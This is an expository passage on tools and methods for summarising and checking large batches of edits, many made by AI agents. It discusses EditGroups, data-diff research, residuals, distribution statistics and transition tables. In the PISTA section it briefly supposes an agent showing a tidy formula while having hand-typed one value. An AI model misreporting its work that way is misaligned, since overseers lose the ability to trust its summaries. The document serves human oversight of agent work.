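Groups can also determine how much a person can undo at once. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, has a tool called EditGroups that collects edits into batches so that people can get an overview of them, discuss them and undo them in a few clicks. A batch consists of similar changes that one user makes at around the same time, according to the tool's introduction, which a developer quotes on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator. Each batch made with a supported editing tool has its own identifier and page.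 OpenRefine, a program for cleaning and uploading data, can link to that page in the description of every edit.

In EditGroups, a batch corresponds to a whole bulk edit, and tags describe the kinds of edit inside it. According to EditGroups' *Batch tagging*, the tags identify actions, languages and properties (types of fact, such as a date of birth). The tool reads most of them from the short summary that accompanies each edit. When the summaries don't show what changed, it checks only a sample of the edits, assuming that a batch generally makes the same sort of change many times. So if one edit in thousands changed a German description by mistake and wasn't in the sample, the batch would have no German tag.

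EditGroups undoes a batch's edits in the background, so the user can close the browser. If someone has changed an item again since the batch, undoing that edit may fail, and the tool moves on to the next. According to EditGroups' *Reverting batches*, only administrators can undo a batch that created or deleted items, because other users could leave it half undone, with new items left over.

EditGroups can't undo only part of a batch, though its documentation lists this as a possible improvement. It is therefore poorly suited to reversing one mistaken edit among thousands of good ones. In the mail example, undoing by kind would work for the deletion, which is the only edit in its group. But using it to restore the lawyer's letter would also return 2,599 newsletters to the inbox. A useful undo function has to work for the whole task, for a group and for a single edit.

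EditGroups also counts how many edits in a batch people have already undone. A high count suggests that the whole batch may be faulty. In the OpenRefine forum post *Download reversions?*, Rachel_Helps describes a batch with at least several hundred incorrect edits. Other Wikidata users had undone some of them because the software had matched entries to the wrong person, and Rachel_Helps wanted to know which ones. Someone suggested downloading the list of edits, which has a column for this, but warned that the column misses edits undone by hand.

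On Wikidata, strangers who know about a person may notice and correct a mistake on that person's page without seeing any summary of the batch. A private mailbox has only one likely reader, so if the owner doesn't notice the lawyer's letter, nobody else will.

Undoing a bulk edit is also a bulk edit, and EditGroups records it as a new batch, according to a feature request on Wikimedia Phabricator. The tool's maintainer writes in *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)*, also on Phabricator, that its background processes sometimes get killed, probably for using too much memory, which interrupts the undo. The person who started the undo then needs a list of which edits the tool reversed and which it didn't.

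### Largest first or rarest first

Miller and Marshall's editor lists the largest groups first and groups with a single item last. This suits people who want to make most of their replacements quickly. The order hardly matters in a four-line summary like the one in the first table, but it becomes important when a program uses more features and produces hundreds of groups.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program groups the edits by action and sender. The agent archived the lawyer's letter and 2,599 newsletters from 220 senders, 70 of whom sent only one. It also labelled 1,400 messages from 60 suppliers, nine of whom sent only one. The program produces 281 groups, and the lawyer's letter is in one of the 80 that contain only one edit.

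Listing the rarest groups first puts the letter in the first 80 lines, which take less than seven minutes to read. Listing the largest groups first puts it somewhere between lines 202 and 281, so an owner who stops after 100 lines won't see it.

When the summary lists the rarest groups first, the owner may lose patience before reaching the lawyer's letter, because 79 of the 80 singletons are correct. The letter is also a singleton only because the agent archived no other messages from the lawyer. If it had archived three of the lawyer's letters, they would come after all the singletons and pairs.

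Mistakes that affect many items are easier to catch when the list starts with the largest groups instead of the rarest. Suppose the agent mistakes all 300 messages from one supplier for newsletters and archives them. In a rarest-first list, this group would be near the bottom, and an owner who reads only the first 100 lines could miss it.

A summary can combine the two orders by grouping edits first by action and new value, then by sender. The top level would have only a few lines, with the largest groups first, so the owner would immediately see a deletion or an unexpected label. Within each group, the owner could choose to see either the most common or the rarest senders first.

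Group size alone can't rank the 80 singletons, because each is a group of one. Outlier ranking orders them by how unusual each edit is. A simpler option is to sort them by possible harm, with deletions first and then messages from people the owner has written to before. If the owner has written to the lawyer but to few of the other senders, the lawyer's letter will be near the top.

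## Describing many edits by one rule and its exceptions

Grouping the fees by percentage change puts 1,199 edits on one line, but someone must first choose percentages as the measure. Software can also work out the pattern from the edits and express it as a change rule, which has a condition that selects items and a transformation that turns their old values into new ones. In the fee example, the condition is "every account" and the transformation is "multiply the fee by 1.05". The rule predicts a new fee for every account, so the software can compare each edit with its prediction. For example, one account's fee is now 1,500, but the rule predicts 1,050.

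Some methods for finding rules produce an exact summary, which must reproduce every edit and so needs a separate line for any edit that doesn't fit the rule. Others produce an approximate summary, which may leave that edit out.

### The shortest exact script

*Towards a Theory of Data-Diff* (Wattanawaroon, Macke and Parameswaran, 2018) studies exact summaries. The goal is to find the shortest list of database commands that turns one version of a table into another. Each command has the form "UPDATE table SET transformation WHERE condition".

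In their example, a table has six rows and two columns, A and B. Column A contains the numbers 0 to 5, and column B starts at 0 everywhere. In the later version, B is 1 in the rows where A is 0, 1 or 2. It is 2 where A is 3 or 4, and 3 where A is 5. One command per row would take six commands, but three are enough:

1. Set B to 1 where A is at most 2.
2. Set B to 2 where A is at least 3.
3. Set B to 3 where A is 5.

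The second command sets the last row to 2, which is wrong, and the third command corrects only that row. Swapping the two would leave the row at 2.

An exact script for the fees would need only two commands. The first multiplies every fee by 1.05, and the second sets the fee of one account, say number 417, to 1,500. An owner who asked for a 5% rise could find the one exception among 1,200 edits by reading those two lines.

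The second command needs a condition that picks out only account 417. In the paper's example, conditions can't use the key, so if other accounts also had a fee of 1,000, no condition on the fee could distinguish account 417 from them and there would be no exact script. A program that summarizes bulk edits should therefore let a condition name an individual item.

Finding the shortest script can take a very long time. If conditions use one column and changes affect another, and every condition has the form "A equals some value", the time needed grows only slightly faster than the number of rows. If conditions can be ranges and each command writes a fixed value, the paper's method takes a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the number of rows, which for 4,000 rows is about 256 trillion. If commands can also add an amount to the old value, the range problem becomes NP-hard, meaning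 that no known method is fast in every large case. With several columns to choose conditions from, the problem is NP-hard even when every condition is an "equals" condition. A mailbox has many such columns, including sender, date, subject and size, so a practical tool has to accept a script that is reasonably short but may not be the shortest.

Wattanawaroon and colleagues also assume that nobody adds or deletes rows. A program would have to list permanently deleted messages separately.

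A script that reproduces every edit exactly can still hide an edit to the wrong record. Suppose the messages the agent archived, including the lawyer's letter, happen to be exactly those that are more than a month old and not from suppliers. The shortest script might then be "archive everything older than a month, except mail from suppliers", which doesn't mention the letter. The owner could still object that this isn't the condition they asked for, but they would have to search for the letter themselves.

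### Inferring the transformation

Shraga and Miller (2023), in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)*, describe Explain-Da-V, a tool that handles more kinds of transformation and chooses a method based on the type of data. In their running example, one person makes a table of films and another produces a new version without documenting the changes.

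For numbers, the tool uses linear regression, which finds the formula of a given form that best fits the values. This shows, for example, that a new column is the running time divided by 60. The tool also tries squares, logarithms, ratios and column totals to find more complicated formulas. For categories that depend on numbers, it builds a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions such as whether the film's rating is at least 8. For text, it searches through sequences of small operations. It can extract the age certificate from "Moana (U)" by splitting the title at the brackets and discarding the rest.

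Explain-Da-V first has to identify which old columns the new values came from, so it looks for columns that completely determine the new values. For example, two films with the same running time in minutes must also have the same running time in hours, so the minutes column is a candidate. A single exception can disrupt this step. If two accounts had an old fee of 1,000 and now have fees of 1,050 and 1,500, the old fee no longer determines the new one. A tool that requires a perfect match would then reject the old fee as the only source and might combine it with an irrelevant column, such as the customer's town.

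Shraga and Miller measure how well an explanation fits by its validity, the share of rows whose new value it reproduces. "Multiply by 1.05" reproduces 1,199 of 1,200 values, so its validity is 99.9%. Many people would read that score as success, so the score alone is a poor summary for somebody looking for an exception, and the software needs to show the row that failed.

When the tool finds no explanation for a change, such as the removal of a row, it labels it "idiopathic", or unexplained. This convention is also useful for bulk edits because it separates unexplained changes from those that follow a pattern.

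Several rules can fit the same changes. In the films table, a new yes/no column fits both "rating above 8.5" and "running time above 150 minutes". Shraga and Miller therefore also measure generalizability, or whether a rule works on a second table that somebody changed in the same way. The ratings in the first table add up to 33.4, so dividing each rating by 33.4 gives the same results as dividing it by the sum of the ratings, but only dividing by the sum works when the films change.

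A single bulk edit usually has no second table to test on, and the choice of rule affects which edits count as exceptions. "Has an unsubscribe link" and "sender isn't in the address book" might each describe nearly all the archived newsletters. An archived letter from a lawyer in the owner's address book is an exception to both rules, but one from a new lawyer whose address the owner hasn't saved is an exception only to the first. The software could try both rules and list the exceptions to each.

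### Trading accuracy for brevity

An exact summary of untidy changes can be almost as long as the change list. He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *CHARLES*, describe a tool that instead balances accuracy against ease of reading. Their example is a table of nine employees whose bonuses changed from one year to the next. Three rules describe all the changes exactly:

- Employees with a PhD get 5% more than last year, plus $1,000.
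- Employees with a master's degree and at least three years' service get 4% more, plus $800.
- Employees with a master's degree and less service get 3% more, plus $400.

A shorter summary, "Everyone receives about 6% increase on last year's bonus," is easier to read but describes the individual edits poorly. Six of the nine bonuses rose by between 9% and 10%, one rose by about 6%, and the two employees with only a bachelor's degree got no increase.

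CHARLES finds its rules in five steps:

1. The user chooses the column to explain. The tool suggests other columns to use in conditions and transformations, and the user can change the selection.
2. For each combination of these columns, the tool fits one formula to all the rows by linear regression.
3. It uses k-means clustering to divide the rows according to their distance from the fitted line, and looks for conditions that describe the resulting parts, such as "has a PhD".
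4. It fits a new formula within each part. Each condition and its formula make one rule, and the rules together make a summary.
5. It scores all the summaries and shows the ten best.

The score of a summary S is:

score(S) = α × accuracy(S) + (1 − α) × interpretability(S)

The user can set α from 0 to 1, and the default is 0.5. To measure accuracy, the tool applies the rules to the old data, adds up the absolute differences from the real new data, and takes the inverse of the total. Interpretability is higher for summaries with fewer rules, simpler conditions and formulas, and round numbers such as 5% instead of 2.479%. It is also higher when each condition covers many rows, because He and colleagues reason that a condition covering few rows explains little of the change.

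That preference suits an analyst who wants to understand a company's pay policy. Somebody checking a bulk edit needs almost the opposite, because a rule for one stray edit covers only one row.

He and colleagues don't say how they scale accuracy to keep it between 0 and 1, so the fee calculation here uses an assumed formula, 1 minus the total error divided by the intended change. The company intended to add 60,000 to its fees in total, and the stray adds another 450. The rule "multiply every fee by 1.05" therefore has an accuracy of 1 − 450/60,000, or 0.9925.

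A second rule for account 417 would raise the accuracy to 1, which adds less than 0.004 to the score when α is 0.5. If the rule also lowers interpretability by 0.1, that subtracts 0.05, so the summary without the second rule ranks higher. The user would have to raise α above about 0.93 to reverse the order.

A harsher scale for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem if the company rounds its fees. Rounding to whole units changes each fee by a quarter of a unit on average, which could add up to an error of about 300 across 1,200 accounts. Harmless rounding could therefore produce a total error similar in size to that from one customer paying 450 too much.

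CHARLES is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no user tests. It works only on numbers and assumes that nobody adds or deletes rows. It can show each part of the data as a rectangle sized by the number of rows it covers, and users can hover over a rectangle to see how accurate its formula is. Even if a summary gave account 417 its own rule, the account's rectangle would take up 1/1,200 of the picture.

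### Residuals

The remedy is to keep the simple rule and list the edits it predicts badly. For every account, the program calculates a residual, which is the actual new value minus the predicted value. It then sorts the residuals from largest to smallest, ignoring the sign.

If the program fits a straight line to the old and new fees, the stray pulls the line slightly towards itself. The old fee of account 417 happens to equal the average, so the slope stays at exactly 1.05 and the whole line rises by 450/1,200, or 0.375. The residuals are then:

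| Account | Old fee | New fee | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 417 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,050.375 | 449.625 |
| Smallest fee | 200 | 210 | 210.375 | −0.375 |
| Largest fee | 5,000 | 5,250 | 5,250.375 | −0.375 |

All 1,199 correct accounts have a residual of −0.375. The stray account's residual is about 1,200 times as large, so the account is first in the list by a wide margin, even though it barely affects the score.

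The shifted line would be a problem for a measure that requires exact matches, such as Shraga and Miller's validity. The fitted formula reproduces none of the 1,200 fees exactly, because every prediction is off by at least 0.375. The program can avoid this by using the most common percentage change instead of the best-fitting line, or by treating small differences as matches.

CHARLES calculates similar distances from a fitted line in its third step. If it divided the fees into two clusters, the stray would be alone in one of them. The tool can isolate the stray and still rank the summary that mentions it below one that doesn't. A version for checking bulk edits could keep this method and print the largest residuals under the chosen summary. An approximate rule plus every nonzero residual is an exact summary, because the reader could reconstruct each edit from it.

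Residuals also reveal a missed record if the program calculates them for every account, not just the changed ones. An account still paying 1,000 would have a residual of about −50. But residuals don't reveal a record that shouldn't have been changed. If the company had promised one customer a fixed price and the agent raised that fee by exactly 5% too, that account's residual would look the same as the others'.

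### Listing exceptions to rules about code

A program can list the items that break a rule even when, as with mail edits, there are no distances to measure. Kim and Notkin (2009) did this for code in *Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes*. Programmers often make the same change in many places. The usual comparison tools list every altered line, so a reviewer can easily miss a place the programmer forgot.

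Their tool, LSdiff, first turns each version of a program into a list of simple facts, for example that a certain method (a named procedure) belongs to a certain class (a larger unit of code), or that the method calls a certain database command. LSdiff then compares the two lists to find the facts that appeared or disappeared, and searches for rules that each account for many of these changes.

In one example, several classes are variants of the class "Service", and each has a "setHost" method. In the old version, all these methods called "SQL.exec". LSdiff finds the rule that they stopped calling it. Three facts support the rule, one each for the classes CmiSvc, RmiSvc and LmiSvc. The one exception is the method in NameSvc, which still calls "SQL.exec". LSdiff also finds a related rule, that methods that dropped "SQL.exec" now call "SafeSQL.exec". The programmer probably meant to replace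 an unsafe command everywhere and missed one place.

LSdiff calculates a rule's accuracy by dividing the number of matches by the total number of matches and exceptions, which gives 3/4, or 0.75, in this example. In their evaluation, Kim and Notkin accepted rules with an accuracy of at least 0.75, at least three matches and at most two conditions, so the example only just qualifies. The search starts with short conditions, adds one condition to each in every possible way and keeps the 100 best candidates at each length. LSdiff then selects a set of rules that covers the same changes with less repetition, and lists every change that no rule covers.

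In *LSdiff*, Loh and Kim (2010) added the tool to Eclipse, a program for writing code, and translated its rules into English. They describe a reviewer who has to check 49 blocks of changes in 17 files. LSdiff condenses the changes into six rules, one of which isn't completely accurate. She opens that rule's exceptions and finds a method that her colleague forgot to update. The changes come from two real versions of a program called DNSJava, but the reviewer is fictional, so her success isn't evidence about real reviewers. UCLA's project page, *Logical Structural Diff*, has another example with six supporting facts and one exception, and explains that clicking on an exception opens the relevant code.

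Kim and Notkin tested LSdiff on 49 sets of changes from three programs, including LSdiff itself. They measured three things:

- Coverage is the share of changed facts that the rules account for. It averaged 75%.
- Conciseness is the number of changed facts divided by the number of lines in the summary, counting both the rules and the leftover facts. The summaries were 9.3 times shorter on average.
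- Added context is the number of facts about unchanged code that the rules mention, such as which classes are variants of "Service". It averaged 9.7.

An ordinary comparison listed an average of 997 changed lines across 16 files, while LSdiff produced seven rules and 27 leftover facts. Coverage reached 98% for some sets of changes, but LSdiff found no rules for others. These figures don't measure whether the summaries help people find mistakes.

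Kim and Notkin also showed five professional software engineers a web page they had made by hand from LSdiff's output. One engineer commented, "This 'except' thing is great!" Another worried that the tool would look for relationships that don't exist. The session was an hour-long discussion, and the researchers didn't count how many forgotten updates the engineers found.

### Exceptions in the mail example

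LSdiff uses "exception" only for an item that meets a rule's condition but didn't change as the rule predicts. It lists an edit that no rule covers as a leftover fact. Exceptions and leftover facts both matter to the owner of a mailbox because they reveal different mistakes.

Suppose the software infers two rules for the mail example. It finds that the agent archived messages with an unsubscribe link, and that it labelled messages from 60 addresses "Suppliers". The four strays then appear as follows:

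| Stray | Meets a condition but lacks the predicted change | Edit that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Odd action | a newsletter that isn't in the archive | 1 deletion |
| Wrong target | no sign | the lawyer's letter, archived without an unsubscribe link |
| Wrong value | a supplier message without the "Suppliers" label | 1 "Personal" label |
| Missed record | a supplier message without a label | no sign |

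Each of the four strays appears in at least one list. To find the missed record, the software has to apply the rules to the 1,000 untouched messages too.

Real mail wouldn't divide so neatly. If 2% of the newsletters have no unsubscribe link, the lawyer's letter will be one of 53 archived messages that no rule covers. The owner could read all 53 in less than five minutes.

The software also has to infer its conditions from the edits, which may contain the mistake. It can identify an address as a supplier's only if the agent labelled other messages from that address. If the overlooked message is the only one from its sender, it won't appear as an exception. If the agent mistakenly archives every message from one supplier, the software may infer a rule that includes the mistake and has no exceptions. The owner would then have to notice the supplier's name in the condition to catch the error.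 Conditions that the owner sets in advance don't have this weakness.

The minimum accuracy also needs adjusting. At LSdiff's setting of 0.75, a rule with 1,400 matches could have as many as 466 exceptions, too many for most people to read carefully. A higher minimum shortens the lists of exceptions but rejects more rules, so more edits are left over.

### Showing the formula that the agent used

When an agent fills a spreadsheet column with a formula, the software can show that formula as the rule instead of having to infer one. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that does this. If one lookup formula changes 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. PISTA also shows which cells the formula reads and which it fills.

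The idea came partly from a test of an earlier version with eight people. That version highlighted every changed cell, and four participants said they still couldn't see the logic behind the values. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but this was impractical for a large range.

PISTA works in steps and pauses after each one that changes data or affects later decisions. The user can then ask questions, correct the step or create an alternative branch to compare results. Sabouri and colleagues compared it with a version without these features, which made all the changes and summarized them. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial spreadsheet task with each version.

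| Average per session | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The first two differences are small for a study of this size, and the paper doesn't report either as statistically significant. The count of problems also includes some that the tool detected itself. The third difference was significant (p = 0.015), so people probably understood the agent's work better with PISTA.

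The study can't show how much of this came from the formulas, because PISTA differed from the plain agent in several ways. Only six of the 16 people used the formula display, while 15 used the branches. Sabouri and colleagues write that participants found checking manageable because they could see the formulas, but this is based on interviews. Nobody has compared a formula with a list of changed cells while keeping everything else the same.

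Sabouri and colleagues argue more broadly that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it works, and that better ways of reviewing finished work aren't enough. By the end of a task, later steps have built on earlier mistakes, and the final result may give no sign of where the reasoning went wrong. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the agent's logic, whereas somebody following along can compare each step with what they expected. Participants said they caught errors this way that they would otherwise have missed, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

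This is a good argument for tasks with a few connected steps, but a weaker one against reviewing afterwards, because the plain agent provided only its own summary. A fairer comparison would include a finished result with every formula and exception listed. The similar completion rates suggest that taking part didn't make the spreadsheets much better.

A bulk edit often combines thousands of decisions in a single step, and nobody would want the agent to pause for each one. It could pause once, before making any changes, and show the rule it intends to apply. The user would then catch a 50% rise for every customer, but not the mistake with the lawyer's letter if the agent decides which messages are newsletters only when it reads them.

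One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so didn't feel the need to check as thoroughly. A neat formula could similarly convince an owner that there are no exceptions. For example, an agent might display "old fee × 1.05" even though it had typed 1,500 into one cell by hand. The software should therefore recalculate every value from the formula and compare the results with the spreadsheet before showing the formula as a summary.

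### What a rule line must state

A rule can replace hundreds of edits in a summary only if the reader can tell where it applies and where it fails. For the fee example, the line could be:

> Fees rose by 5% on 1,199 of the 1,200 accounts. The exception is account 417, whose fee went from 1,000 to 1,500 instead of 1,050.

The line has four parts. The owner can compare the condition, "all 1,200 accounts", with the accounts they meant to include, and the transformation, multiplication by 1.05, with the 5% they asked for. The third part is the number covered, 1,199, and the fourth is the exception, which lists the account, both fees and the predicted value. Without the exception, the owner would know from "correct for 1,199" that something was wrong but would have to search for it.

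The software can check the line by making sure that the numbers add up:

items that meet the condition = items that follow the rule + exceptions

Edits that meet none of the conditions need a separate line, or the summary could omit the lawyer's letter even though all the equations balance. If there are hundreds of exceptions, the rule is probably too broad, and the software should look for narrower rules instead of cutting the list short. It should also state any tolerance it uses, such as half a unit for rounding, because a wide tolerance can count an exception as a match.

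The software must be able to test the condition separately from the agent's decision. "All messages that the agent considered newsletters: archived, 2,600 of 2,600, no exceptions" has the right form, but it counts the lawyer's letter as a match because the agent considered it a newsletter. When the software can't find a testable condition, it should report that it found no rule and show the edits in groups.

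## Comparing distributions before and after

Software can also summarize a bulk edit by describing the whole dataset before and after the edit, without finding a rule. A field's distribution is the set of its values and how often each one occurs. For categories, such as labels, a program counts the items with each value. For numbers, it usually draws a histogram, which divides the range into intervals called bins and has a bar for each. Most tools add summary statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median (the middle value) and number of missing entries.

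The display in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) shows a column's old and new statistics side by side. AutoProfiler, the tool in *Dead or Alive* (2023), updates its histograms and statistics whenever an analyst's code changes the data. In one example, an analyst converts a column of floor areas from text to numbers. The new histogram shows that the conversion worked, but the share of missing entries has risen by 0.3%, presumably because some of the text wasn't a number.

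### Questions about the whole task

Distributions are good for spotting mistakes that affect many items. If the agent in the fee example raised every fee by 50% instead of 5%, the mean would go from 1,000 to 1,500. If it used the correct 5% but stopped halfway through the records, the mean would reach only about 1,025. The range of the axis can also reveal errors, such as a broken sensor or a faulty rescaling of the data, according to *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024).

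In *Data Diff*, Sutton, Hobson and colleagues (2018) describe training a model to predict which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days. Each year of data had about 100,000 patient records with 4,000 columns each, or about 400 million cells, too many to check by reading. When the 2014 records arrived, a simple comparison with the three previous years found unusual statistics in columns 562 to 568. The hospital then checked the scripts that had prepared the data and found a subtle bug.

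The same paper quotes an email about another data set, in which 2,000 people were over 100 years old and 1,400 were over 120. The sender suspected that somebody had mixed up months and years. A histogram of ages would make the error obvious, even to a reader who knew nothing about the individual patients.

### How little one edit moves a distribution

The stray fee of 1,500 raises the mean by only 0.375 and leaves the minimum and maximum unchanged. In a histogram with bins 250 wide, one account moves from the 1,000–1,250 bar to the 1,500–1,750 bar. If the tallest bar represents 200 accounts and is 200 pixels high, each of those two bars is off by one pixel.

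The owner of the data also can't compare the new histogram with a correct one, only with the old one. The intended rise has already changed most of the bars, since every old fee from about 953 to 999 crosses the boundary at 1,000, so the owner can't pick out one more account in the wrong bar. *NoteFlow* (2025), which describes a tool that updates charts as data changes, acknowledges that some changes are imperceptible in a chart even when they matter for later analysis.

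A program can instead express the difference between two distributions as a single number. For numeric columns, Sutton and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

KS = the largest value, over all x, of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of values in the first set that are at most x, and F₂(x) is the same share in the second set. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Between the correct new fees and the actual ones, it is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008, because for any x from 1,050 up to 1,500, one account's fee is on the wrong side of x. In the standard test for two independent samples of 1,200, a distance is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least about 0.055. That would require about 67 fees on the wrong side of the same x.

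For categories, Sutton and colleagues add up the absolute differences between each category's two shares. In the mail example, labeling one message "Personal" instead of "Suppliers" changes two shares by 1/5,000 each, so the distance is 0.0004.

Some of these measures would catch a larger error more easily. If the agent had set the fee to 1,000,000, the mean would be about 1,882 and the maximum would reveal the mistake. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would still be 1/1,200, because it depends on how many values are on the wrong side of x, not how far away they are. The histogram would be almost useless, though a reader might wonder why its axis runs to a million. With 20 equal bins, each would be about 50,000 wide, so the first bar would contain all 1,199 correct fees and the wrong fee's bar, at the far right, would be less than a pixel high.

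Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose two accounts with old fees of 1,000 and 2,000 get each other's new fees, so the first customer pays 2,100 instead of 1,050 and the second pays 1,050 instead of 2,100. The set of new fees is the same as in a correct run, and so are the total, mean, maximum, histogram and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. No statistic that uses only the set of new values can detect the swap.

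### Explaining a shift with Data Diff

Sutton and colleagues wanted more than a number that says two distributions differ. Their tool, datadiff, looks for a "patch", a short list of operations that would make the second of two tables look as if it came from the same source as the first. The operations can reorder, insert, delete or replace columns, rename the categories in a column, or multiply a numeric column by one constant and add another. It finds the patch in three steps:

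1. For each pair of columns, one from each table, it finds the renaming or the two constants that bring the distributions closest together.
2. It adds a penalty for each operation, so that it changes a column only if this reduces the distance enough.
3. It matches the columns of the two tables so that the total of distances and penalties is as small as possible.

To set the penalties, the tool repeatedly draws two random samples from the same table. Any difference between them is due to chance, so the tool adjusts the penalties until each type of operation appears in about 5% of these comparisons.

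Sutton and colleagues tested datadiff by splitting nine public data sets in half at random and altering one half. When they made a single alteration, the tool detected 89% of the changes of scale and 98% of the category renamings. However, it correctly matched the old categories to the new ones in only 31% of the renamings it detected.

Their case study of British broadband data shows how this can go wrong. Between 2013 and 2014, the publisher renamed some connection types. The tool correctly identified the column, but its patch turned "Cable" into "ADSL2+" and a type of fibre connection into "Cable", even though "Cable" meant the same thing in both years. The correct patch would have merged two fibre categories, which the tool couldn't do. It also proposed multiplying one measure of lost data by 384 and another by 141. These measures had changed because the connections had improved, not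 because anyone had changed the units.

In *AI Assistants* (2022), an analyst used datadiff to compare the 2014 data with the 2015 data, which had a new column for England, Wales and Scotland. The tool matched this column to three old columns in turn, each of which also had three categories, and the analyst had to reject each match.

These mistakes happen because the tool doesn't assume that the rows of the two tables correspond, so it has to match categories by how common they are. That makes sense for two annual surveys of different households. For the fee example, it would probably report only a multiplication by 1.05, because the remaining distance of 1/1,200 is too small to justify another operation. Sutton and colleagues didn't test whether the patches help people, which they thought might require an extensive study.

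A change list contains the old and new values of the same item, so software that summarizes a bulk edit doesn't have to guess.

### The distribution of changes

Dividing each account's new fee by its old fee gives a distribution with only two values:

| New fee ÷ old fee | Accounts |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1,199 |
| 1.50 | 1 |

The mistake is obvious in this table but was invisible in the histogram of fees. Customers' fees differ by a factor of up to 25, so almost any wrong fee looks like some other customer's correct one. Dividing each account's new fee by its old one removes these differences and leaves the effect of the edit, which should be identical for every account. The ratio of 1.50 is about 35 standard deviations above the mean, and AutoProfiler flags anything more than three from the mean as a possible outlier.

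The two customers whose fees were swapped also stand out, with ratios of 2.10 and 0.525. Unlike a residual, the ratio doesn't depend on a fitted rule, so there is no prediction for the agent's mistakes to distort.

A careless summary can hide the stray again. The average ratio is 1.050375, which rounds to the expected 1.05. In a bar chart where the bar for 1,199 accounts is 200 pixels high, the bar for one account is a sixth of a pixel high. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, the bar for one account has no height. The summary should print the counts, or at least the smallest and largest ratios.

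Ratios are the right measure of change when the instruction is a 5% rise, and differences are right for a flat increase of 50. Suppose the correct edits in a 5% rise add between 10 and 250 to each fee, but one account's fee goes from 200 to 300 instead of 210. The difference of 100 is within the range of the correct edits, but the ratio is 1.50 instead of 1.05. For dates, the program can count the days each one moved. Accounts with an old fee of zero need their own line because they have no ratio.

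The program should also include accounts that the agent didn't change, so that a missed account appears with a ratio of 1.00. In the bonus example from He and colleagues, the two employees without an increase would look like missed records too, and only somebody who knows the company's policy could tell that it left their bonuses unchanged.

This method works best when the correct changes are similar to each other. If the company had negotiated each rise separately, and the rises ranged from nothing to 60%, a mistaken 50% rise would look normal.

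### Transition tables

Categories have no ratios, but a program can count how many items moved from each old value to each new one. For example, four salespeople at a company share 1,200 accounts. Helen is leaving, so her manager tells an agent to give all her accounts to Paul. The agent does so, but it also gives one of Ruth's accounts to Omar and one of Omar's to Ruth.

| Owner | Accounts before | Accounts after |
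|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 400 | 400 |
| Omar | 350 | 350 |
| Helen | 250 | 0 |
| Paul | 200 | 450 |

These counts are exactly what the manager expected. The transition table, with old owners in the rows and new owners in the columns, reveals both strays:

| From ↓ / to → | Ruth | Omar | Helen | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 399 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 349 | 0 | 0 |
| Helen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
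| Paul | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Each row adds up to an owner's count before the task, and each column adds up to an owner's count afterwards. Many tables share the same row and column totals, so the counts alone can't rule out a swap. The manager expected one large number in Helen's row and no movement in the others, so the two single accounts are easy to see.

The cells on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, count the items that kept their value. The other nonzero cells match the groups a program gets by sorting edits by old and new value. The table also includes the unchanged items, so the reader can look for a move that should have happened but didn't. If the agent had left one account with Helen, the cell where her row and column meet would contain a 1, though the simpler table would also show a 1 in its "after" column.

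The transition table has less of an advantage in the mail example because all 5,000 messages start in the inbox without a label. For a more realistic comparison, assume that the mailbox also has 312 messages in the trash and 85 labeled "Personal", none of which the task covers.

| Stray | Counts before and after | Transition table |
|---|---|---|
| Odd action | Trash goes from 312 to 313 | inbox to trash: 1 |
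| Wrong target | no sign | no sign |
| Wrong value | "Personal" goes from 85 to 86 | no label to "Personal": 1 |
| Missed record | no sign | no sign |

Both summaries show the same two strays, but the one-message rise from 312 to 313 is easier to overlook than a 1 in a cell that should be empty. The rise also disappears if the owner retrieves an old message from the trash while the agent is working. The count is then 312 before and after, but the transition table has a 1 in each direction.

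A transition table doesn't reveal the lawyer's letter or the overlooked supplier message because it shows only the field that changed, and both messages have the same values in that field as their neighbours.

### Why "other" hides strays

Charts often show the most common categories and combine the rest as "other". AutoProfiler displays only the ten most common values of a column. An owner with 25 labels might therefore never see that one message got the wrong label.

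If all four mail strays happened in one run, a summary might read "2,600 archived, 1,399 labelled Suppliers, 2 other". The last two are a deletion and a wrong label. Combining them hides the deletion, which even a simple count of actions would have revealed. The reader can't judge whether "2 other" is harmless without opening it, and the small number makes that seem unnecessary.

Transition tables grow quickly, which makes combining categories more tempting. A table for 40 salespeople has 1,600 cells. Most are empty, though, so the program can list only the moves that occurred. If the list is still too long, the program should combine the common, expected moves and keep the rare ones separate. "3,999 messages archived or labelled Suppliers" loses some detail, but it leaves room for one line about the deletion and another about the "Personal" label.

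*Illuminating Patterns of Divergence* (2025) describes SmartDiff, a tool that compares frequency tables from two versions of a data set and detects values that have appeared or disappeared. If an agent mistyped "Suppliers" as "Supliers", this comparison would reveal the new label. It wouldn't flag the "Personal" label if the owner already used it for other messages, but a list of moves would show it.

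### TACO

*TACO* (Niederer, Stitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a visual tool that compares versions of a table by matching row and column identifiers. It uses different colours for added rows or columns, removed ones and changed values, and shows reordering and merged rows separately. The user starts with a timeline that has a bar for each new version, selects two versions to see which parts of the table changed, and can then open a heat map that colours each cell by how much its value changed.

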